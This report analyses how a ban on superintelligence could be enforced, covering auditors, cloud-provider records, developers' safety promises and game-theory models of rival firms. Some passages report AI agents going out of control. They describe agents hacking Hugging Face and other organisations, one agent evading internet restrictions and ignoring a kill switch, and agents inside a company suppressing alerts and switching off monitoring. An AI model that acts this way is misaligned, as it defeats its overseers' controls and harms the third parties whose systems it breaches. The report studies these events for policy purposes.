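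Tuch discusses a proposal by the law professor Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modeled on money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to report any suspicion of wrongdoing to the regulator, and would be immune from lawsuits if they did so in good faith. This would make it harder for them to avoid trouble by refusing to look for wrongdoing. Tuch supports the idea but sees a problem with the immunity. Broad immunity would leave a gatekeeper little reason to keep investigating once it had reported a suspicion. But if the immunity is narrow, the report may count as proof that the gatekeeper knew of the danger and should have done more.

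Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. By contrast, Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* argues that companies should get credit for using outside compliance experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability or at least have to disclose their work. Huang cites a stricter proposal from John Coffee, a law professor, to base penalties for careless gatekeepers on their annual revenue.

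Full liability for an AI catastrophe would bankrupt any verifier, so nobody would take the job without some protection. A verifier could afford a fine for failing to report its findings or skipping promised checks, and the fine would give it a reason to look. The bill instead relies mainly on the threat of losing the licence, which depends on the government.

The verifier could partly bypass a federal government that wasn't interested in enforcement. The bill lets the verifier refer violations to state attorneys general who have signed up to receive them, and those attorneys general could sue the developer for up to $1 million a day. But if the US attorney general then brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file its own lawsuit and settle it for a small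 sum.

### Combining the two kinds of record

Cloud providers know how much computing a developer used but not what it was for. Auditors can read the developer's explanations, though these may omit things the auditors don't know about. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a 2010 article by Tuch, criticised earlier research for treating each gatekeeper as if it worked alone. He later suggested encouraging gatekeepers to share information, because each may know too little to become suspicious on its own.

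Financial auditors write to a client's bank to confirm how much money the client has, instead of trusting the client's own statement. An AI auditor could similarly ask an AI firm's cloud provider to confirm how much computing the firm used.

1. Each cloud provider tells the auditor how many chips the developer rented and for how long.
2. The developer lists every large training run and other major use of those chips.
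3. The auditor compares the totals and asks about any gap.
4. The auditor checks a random sample of the listed runs against the code and the records of the machines.

To hide a run, a developer would then have to disguise it as something else on the list and prepare false records that could withstand the sample. That would take more people, any of whom might reveal the run. Estimates of chip use are imprecise, however, so a large developer could still hide a forbidden experiment within the margin of error.

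An independent check can raise the chance of detection. Suppose employees, journalists and officials together have a one-in-three chance of exposing a project, and an auditor with access to the cloud records has the same chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the project is 56%. In the running example, with the same even chances of prosecution and conviction, the expected penalty rises from $83 billion to $139 billion. The increase is smaller if the same deception works on both, for example if the developer tells its staff and its auditor the same convincing lie about what a model is for.

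For Google, Meta and xAI, the auditor would have to use chip invoices, electricity bills and site visits instead of the cloud provider's figures. These would expose an unexplained cluster at a known site, but not a data centre that a shell company had leased abroad, unless the auditor could also get records from its chip and power suppliers.

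## How AI developers have treated existing rules and promises

An auditor who compares a developer's training runs with its cloud bills still relies on the developer to describe those runs honestly. Developers' past conduct gives some idea of how far to trust them. Since 2023 they have made safety promises to governments, and since August 2025 laws in the European Union and then California have turned some of those promises into legal duties.

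These commitments differ in what happens to a company that breaks them and in how easily outsiders would notice.

| Rule or promise | Penalty for a breach | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | None | Yes, by looking for the document |
| Protect models from theft (White House, 2023) | None | Rarely |
| Pause training if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, 2023 to 2026) | None | Only with inside knowledge |
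| Follow one's own safety framework (California, 2026) | Up to $1 million per violation | Partly, but the wording is open to dispute |
| Report critical safety incidents (California, 2026) | Up to $1 million per violation | Rarely, unless a victim or an employee speaks up |
| Keep "robust internal controls" (White House accord, 2026) | None | Rarely |

Breaches of a superintelligence ban could lead to prison and dissolution but would be hard to detect. None of these rules has both features, so they are an imperfect guide to how developers would treat a ban.

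### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Apple joined in 2024, but xAI isn't on the list. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

1. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company offered rewards to outsiders who found security flaws.
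2. They searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports.
3. They gave a company one point for each question on which its documents showed that it had kept its word.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon came next, each with at least 60%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

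Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it may guard its models well without saying so, and the signatories had mostly not promised to publish evidence. A company can also get too much credit, since it earned a point for supporting the education of students and workers even if it would have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to check whether companies kept them.

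It was unclear which models the promises covered. The July 2023 version applied to models "overall more powerful" than the best then available, such as GPT-4. For the companies that joined that September, the comparison was with their own best model. Nobody specified how to measure overall power, so the promises were as vague as the ban's "most domains" test.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that describe which risks they would find intolerable and what they would do as their models approached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. This promise is the closest thing to a superintelligence ban that developers have accepted, but each company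 chose its own thresholds.

Eight of the 20 had still not published a framework when that paper appeared, even though anyone could see that they hadn't. All five of the main developers had published one. They may have had more staff to write it, but journalists and politicians were also most likely to ask them about it.

AI companies' published safety frameworks have large gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are natural in a young industry, but a company that had copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

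These grades measure what the companies promised, and nobody has measured as thoroughly whether they kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can check, such as a manager's signature on the test results.

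### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more definite promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It relies instead on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review. It has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over them.

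An executive gave the company's main argument, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if those competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image is odd because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast precisely so that he couldn't change his mind when the sirens sang.

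PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* sums up the main criticism in its title. Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when competitors were already racing, so it knew that keeping it might mean falling behind. A company that withdraws such a promise when that prospect gets close gives outsiders little reason to rely on its next one. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change and published the new text, which is very different from secretly ignoring the old one. A pause by one company might also have done little except put a less careful company in the lead.

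Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Making voluntary promises binding may also give every company a legal reason to promise less. Nothing shows that this influenced Anthropic, which cut its promise in the law's second month. The promises are still easy to change, and Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

A company can't rewrite a statute in this way. A ban would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, which should weaken its objection to stopping alone. But an executive who suspected those rivals were cheating could use the same objection to justify a breach.

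### California's SB 53 and the European rules

SB 53, the California law that protects AI whistleblowers, also regulates AI developers, most strictly those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these developers must publish a safety framework, report on the risks of models they use internally and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue to collect fines for violations.

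The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place.

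OpenAI denied any breach and called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability. It admitted it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

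The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty appears to have followed. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how a company defends itself under a vague rule than of a breach. It also shows that being cautious can make a company easier to accuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence before using the label, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case.

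A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework said that if a model reached the "Critical" level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several safety experts thought the models had reached that level (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about this. Even the founder of the Midas Project conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because it referred to security flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have found the most serious kind.

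In August OpenAI slowed its training but continued with smaller runs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September OpenAI classed another model, Astra, as Critical, and it began releasing Astra two days later. This was consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then, but OpenAI itself decided what counted as adequate. Under the proposed ban, a department or a court would at least make that decision instead of the developer.

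The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to have a safety framework since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a breach by any of the five main developers.

AI companies were divided over a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code went further than the Act. Meta broke no law by refusing, since it can meet the Act's requirements in other ways. But it showed that it was willing to resist a regulator in public, which the other four mostly preferred to avoid.

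### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California did sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but under older, broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026, accusing the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, which would break the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that the testing was a public nuisance.

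OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself, and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major developer had found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

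The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. But OpenAI has more to fear from the state's demands that it change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

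In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over documents that give a fuller account of what happened. Writers who sued Anthropic over pirated books learned a great deal this way. If OpenAI settles early, the public may learn much less.

The case matters for a ban because a state brought it while the president was urging the industry to regulate itself. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so California might argue that it covers breaches of a federal ban. Congress could prevent such suits by reserving enforcement to the federal government. The penalties would be far milder than dissolution, but a hostile president couldn't simply order the state's lawyers to stop.

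### What prompted the 2026 pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, though no law required it to. On 18 August it announced that it had gone two weeks without any reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company restricted models from running code in its research clusters until it had a safer way to do it. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

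OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might be a Critical risk. Officially, OpenAI said the changes weren't solely a response to the attack. But Mia Glaese, its head of research, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another incident like it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

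It is unclear whether OpenAI would have paused if the attack had stayed secret, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. By August, journalists and safety experts were putting pressure on the company, and it would have been hard to carry on as before.

The Astra case is a better test, because the evidence came from inside the company and outsiders couldn't have known about it. OpenAI extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools once it decided, on 7 August, that the model might be a Critical risk. This suggests that OpenAI would take some precautions without being caught first. But it was already under scrutiny by then, and it had a selfish reason to act. California alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems.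 Any company would want to stop a training run that was attacking its computers, whether or not anyone else knew. The owner of a secret superintelligence project that seemed to be going well would have no such reason to stop.

Anthropic's restraint depended more clearly on OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that went back to April. The timing suggests that the OpenAI case prompted Anthropic either to look for breaches or to disclose ones it already knew about. In August Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Without the Hugging Face case, it might have continued the same tests for months.

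OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* says the agent bypassed several safeguards and didn't respond to a "kill switch". The company caught the problem itself and stopped the run, but California was already investigating it, so it didn't make this decision in private either.

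Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI might well have done this even if no outsider could have found out, since customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions. It gave up only the release, whereas the proposed ban also covers development.

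All of these pauses were also temporary. A company that stops for two weeks can hope to make up the lost time, and may even gain if it comes back with a more reliable product. Under a permanent ban, it would never get the product.

### How quickly the companies reported incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed embarrassing incidents, but not equally fast.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told anyone outside |
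|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, publicly |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, publicly |
| OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics | June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government |

In the Australian case, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government after learning that its agent had got into the portal. OpenAI may have spent part of that time checking what the agent had done. But it took only one day to go public about the Hugging Face incident, where the victim had already raised the alarm. Publicity is the obvious explanation for the difference, though one comparison can't prove it.

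SB 53's 15-day deadline would have run out before 10 September unless OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. But the deadline probably didn't apply. According to the National Law Review's summary, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody has suggested that the access to health statistics caused either. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its safety controls, so a prosecutor might have argued that this had happened instead.

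OpenAI says it hasn't identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but California's complaint offers the Australian portal as a counterexample. The complaint also says the company answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

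OpenAI has sometimes volunteered information that no outsider could have discovered. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because there was no victim to go public first. Inspectors enforcing a ban would also want this kind of report most.

But Bonta then cited the report in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers will presumably review the next such report more carefully before it is published.

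### The White House accord and a criminal ban

The newest promise is among the weakest. On 29 September 2026, leaders of all five main developers and Nvidia's chief executive signed an accord at the White House on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

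The companies will probably comply with the parts of the accord that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a company has set up a committee, but only insiders know whether it has ever stopped a training run. After 2023, the companies that signed the earlier White House commitments published far more about their public work than about their security. The accord gives them no stronger reason to do better.

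Past behavior can't safely be extrapolated to a criminal ban, because the ban would greatly change developers' incentives. An executive who recklessly broke it could go to prison, while one who ignores the accord risks some bad press. Companies that treat promises casually may still take criminal law very seriously. But none of the existing rules asked a developer to give up its main goal for good, so even perfect compliance with them wouldn't show that it would accept a ban. The record also contains only the breaches that someone found or a company admitted.

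The disputes over wording are a safer guide. OpenAI relied on ambiguity when the most it faced was a fine, and it would have far more reason to do so if the alternative were dissolution. Its lawyers would probably dispute the meaning of "most domains" long before anyone had to decide whether to break the law secretly.

The proposed ban would probably make developers less willing to disclose breaches, just as very heavy penalties can lead tanker captains to hide oil spills. In 2026 a developer that admitted its models had escaped could expect criticism, an investigation and perhaps a lawsuit. Under the ban, unauthorised cyberattacks are among the characteristics that can make a model illegal, so the same admission could become evidence in a criminal trial. To keep companies reporting, the law would have to protect those that promptly reported an accidental breach and shut the model down, while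 still punishing those that built an illegal model on purpose.

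## Whether the pressures add up, and what each firm expects of its rivals

A developer that broke a superintelligence ban would risk trouble from its staff, shareholders, lenders, insurers, cloud providers and auditors. These pressures are linked because most take effect only after somebody exposes the breach, and a government that disliked the ban would weaken several of them at once. A developer also has to guess what its rivals are doing, and that guess may influence it more than any of these pressures.

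### Combining the chances of detection

Suppose that in a given year employees have a 20% chance of exposing a secret project, while the auditor and the cloud provider have a 10% chance each. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648,

so the chance of detection is about 35%.

If the auditor and the cloud provider learn of the project only when an employee speaks up, they can confirm the employee's account but never expose the project themselves, so the total chance of exposure stays at 20%. If they need a tip for half of their discoveries, each has a 5% chance of exposing the project without one, and the total is about 28%.

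In the running example, a developer worth $1,000 billion expects to gain $50 billion from the project, and one in four discovered breaches ends in dissolution.

| How the auditor and cloud provider find out | Chance of detection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 35% | $88 billion |
| Half the time through an employee | 28% | $69 billion |
| Only through an employee | 20% | $50 billion |

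The same three parties easily deter the developer in the top row. In the bottom row, the penalty only equals the gain, so the developer has no financial reason to obey.

Penalising pressures raise the expected penalty in proportion to the chance of detection, so with no chance of detection the expected penalty stays at zero. Suppose that investors and customers would cost the developer $250 billion if the government discovered a breach but didn't dissolve it. The average cost of a discovered breach then rises from $250 billion to $437.5 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty rises to about $88 billion, as much as three independent detectors achieve without any private penalties.

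An auditor that only confirms an employee's report can be as useful as one that finds breaches on its own. In this example, one discovered breach in four goes unpunished because a court isn't convinced that the ban covers the work. If the auditor's records always settled that question, the chance of conviction would rise from 50% to 100%, and a 20% chance of detection would produce an expected penalty of $100 billion.

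Real auditors will probably depend on employees to some extent, because they have to know that a project exists before they can ask about it. They may also prefer to wait until an employee has gone public, because they don't want to lose a client's business. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year on average, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers haven't given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

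### When the government opposes the ban

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

A government hostile to the ban would decline to prosecute breaches, and this would weaken the other pressures on firms too. Employees would have less reason to report a breach to officials who didn't want to hear about it, verifiers would have less to fear from missing one, and investors would mark a firm's shares down less for committing one.

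Suppose that such a government cuts the chance of prosecution from 50% to 10% and that each of the three parties becomes half as likely to expose the project. Even if the three are independent, the chance of detection falls from 35% to 19%, and the expected penalty falls from $88 billion to about $9 billion. The cut in prosecutions alone would lower the expected penalty to $18 billion.

The administration enforcing a superintelligence ban could easily be one that had tried to stop it. President Trump still opposed broad restrictions on AI after the midterms (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*), and if Congress overrode his veto, his administration would be in charge of enforcing the law. Pressure from state prosecutors, journalists and shareholders who sue would weaken least, because they don't answer to the president.

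### What a firm does when it can't see its rival

A firm's gain from a breach depends on whether other developers obey, though this report has so far treated it as fixed. In an assurance game, each party prefers to obey if it expects the others to obey, and to breach if it doesn't. The table shows one firm's payoffs in such a game, where a higher number is better.

| | Rival obeys | Rival breaches |
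|---|---|---|
| Firm obeys | 3 | 0 |
| Firm breaches | 2 | 1 |

The firm likes it best when nobody builds superintelligence. It least likes obeying while its rival builds one.

Let x be the chance that the rival obeys. Obeying is worth 3x on average, and breaching is worth 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. The firm obeys if

3x > 1 + x,

which means that x must be above 50%. Two such firms could settle into obeying or into breaching, and either choice would confirm what each expected of the other.

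If breaching alone is worth 4 instead of 2, breaching is worth 1 + 3x on average. This is always more than the 3x from obeying, so a firm does better to breach even if it is certain that its rival will obey. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms breach and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had obeyed.

Between the two versions, the more valuable a lone superintelligence looks, the more confident a firm must be that its rivals will obey. If breaching alone is worth T, the firm obeys when that confidence, x, is above 1 / (4 − T). The threshold is 50% when T is 2 and 67% when T is 2.5. Once T reaches 3, no amount of confidence is enough.

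Outside pressures can change what the firm does in either game. If the expected penalty for a breach is worth 0.5, the firm in the assurance game obeys as long as x, the chance that its rival obeys, is above 25%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty worth more than 1 makes obeying the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival faces similar pressures, so the firm also has more reason to expect it to obey.

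The more rivals a firm has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will obey. A frontier developer has four main competitors, and one that cheats may be enough to spoil the outcome for the rest. If each of the four independently has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them do is 41%. For that chance to reach 50%, each would need about an 84% chance of obeying.

### Which version fits AI developers

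Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It cites *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But firms face that pressure in both games, because obeying alone is worth 0 in each. The employees' request for government help in slowing everyone down also fits both, since even firms in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a rule they all had to follow.

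The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back. OpenAI's leaders offered some evidence of what they would do on 30 November 2026, when they complained in *People must remain in control of the future* of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would have no use for that knowledge, since it would breach either way. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. If they meant it, building one alone is worth much less than 4 to them unless they are confident of controlling it.

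The same day, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller research runs continued.

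In a simple prisoner's dilemma, no firm would hold back alone, but these steps may have been only a small sacrifice for Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

Sceptics think money will determine what firms do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for market share and investors' cash, and notes in his newsletter that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Low expectations of rivals can also prevent cooperation in an assurance game. According to thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that others would go ahead regardless. A firm that believes this should break the ban in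 either game. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that by September Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all backed Amodei's call for restraint, which should have made each of them somewhat more confident in the others.

However, they were agreeing to slow down, not to stop. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," Altman wrote, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A firm gets a payoff of 3 from obeying together only if it is happy with a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. An executive who expects superintelligence to cure diseases might value that world at only 1.5. If he still values building it alone at 2, he will breach the ban however much he trusts his rivals. The developers' statements therefore suggest that slowing down together is an assurance game, but a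 permanent ban could easily put some of them in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How rivals could reassure one another

In an assurance game, a developer that wants to obey needs evidence that its rivals are obeying. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own scores as a start. Microsoft's AI chief replied that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also doesn't name anyone to verify the safety milestones that would let developers pass a limit. A developer could also publish accurate scores for its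 lawful models and leave out a secret, forbidden one.

Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find violations, but they would see only the models that a company planned to release.

Some developers already know more about their rivals than their rivals know about them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computers to Anthropic and can see how heavily Anthropic uses them, but Anthropic has no similar information about xAI. SpaceX might therefore be fairly sure that Anthropic was obeying the ban, at least on those machines, while Anthropic would have to guess about xAI.

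*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A statute has an advantage over a private agreement here, because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything with their competitors. A public law also lets every developer know that the others know the rule and the penalty. John Schulman hoped the employees' statement, which he signed, would create similar "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. But in an assurance game, where each firm prefers to comply only if the others do, a law that everyone expects others to break can discourage compliance.

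### The objection that a ban stops only the scrupulous

Some opponents of a ban that nobody can verify think it would be worse than no ban at all.

1. Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a developer is obeying.
2. Scrupulous developers would obey anyway.
3. Unscrupulous developers would carry on in secret.
4. An unscrupulous developer would be less careful with a superintelligence.
5. The ban would therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

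Amodei has argued that regulation is the best way to slow AI because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The objection is that a law wouldn't restrain those companies in practice if nobody could verify compliance. The blogger thezvi has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily game them, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could too. He also thinks Anthropic already wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and keeps another "for real". If he is right, the difference between scrupulous and unscrupulous developers is less clear than the objection implies.

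A company's size, as well as its character, affects whether it obeys. The largest companies have the most employees who could reveal a violation, the most lenders who could call in loans and the most business to lose. An unscrupulous large company may therefore obey out of fear, while a small company with little to lose can't yet afford the computers it would need to break the ban. This argument is weaker for xAI and Meta, because each has a dominant founder and owns most of its data centres.

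The ban would also slow the developers that broke it. Besides giving up sales and investment, a secret project couldn't recruit openly and would lose the benefit of its rivals' discoveries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a company in the lead "accelerates the field", so a leader that stopped would presumably slow the others down. A slower project is also more likely to be detected. If the chance of detection is 20% a year, the total chance rises from 36% for a two-year project to 59% for a four-year one.

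These delays may shrink over time. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* quotes estimates that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have originally cost about $43,000, and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. If the cost of a superintelligence fell as quickly, companies with much less to lose could eventually attempt one. Researchers who wanted to build superintelligence might also leave a developer that obeyed the ban for one that didn't.

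Even if only unscrupulous developers carry on, the ban makes a catastrophe more likely only if they succeed often enough. Suppose that without a ban somebody is certain to build superintelligence. A careful developer gets there first 70% of the time and causes a catastrophe in 10% of those cases. A careless one gets there first 30% of the time and causes a catastrophe in 40% of those cases. The overall risk is

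0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

Under the ban, only careless developers continue, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% multiplied by their chance of success. The ban increases the risk if that chance is above 47.5%. If careful developers would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time instead of 10%, the risk without a ban is 33%, and the ban increases it only if careless developers' chance of success is above 82.5%.

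These probabilities are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. An unverifiable ban might stop the wrong companies, which should worry people a great deal if they trust the careful developers to control a superintelligence, but hardly at all if they think nobody can.

### Foreign competitors

A national ban doesn't bind rivals in other countries. An American executive could argue that a Chinese developer will build superintelligence anyway, so obeying the ban only ensures that America loses. In the assurance game, if a rival is sure to go ahead, x falls to zero, and the firm breaches the ban unless the expected penalty exceeds 1. The argument also makes a breach look patriotic, which could help an executive persuade the staff and the government to overlook it.

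This argument has powerful supporters. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown on similar grounds. Those grounds are also part of Amodei's case against a pause. Leahy and Alfour note that the Chinese company Alibaba openly pursues superintelligence.

How much this should worry a developer depends on the size of its lead. If Chinese companies are years behind, an American firm can obey for a while without expecting to lose. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead, and thezvi believes America's lead is big enough to make the problem manageable. But Axios reports fear among American developers and policymakers that Chinese models anyone can download are closing the gap. A long ban would eventually use up any lead unless other countries joined it or export controls held them back.

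ControlAI, the campaign group Leahy and Alfour write for, answers the argument by separating superintelligence from its precursors, such as computing power and today's AI systems. Precursors help armies, scientists and businesses, so a country that gives them up alone weakens itself. Leahy and Alfour therefore oppose an American ban on new data centres. They would limit precursors through international agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. But they think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a superintelligence would be uncontrollable and could overthrow the government of the country that built it.

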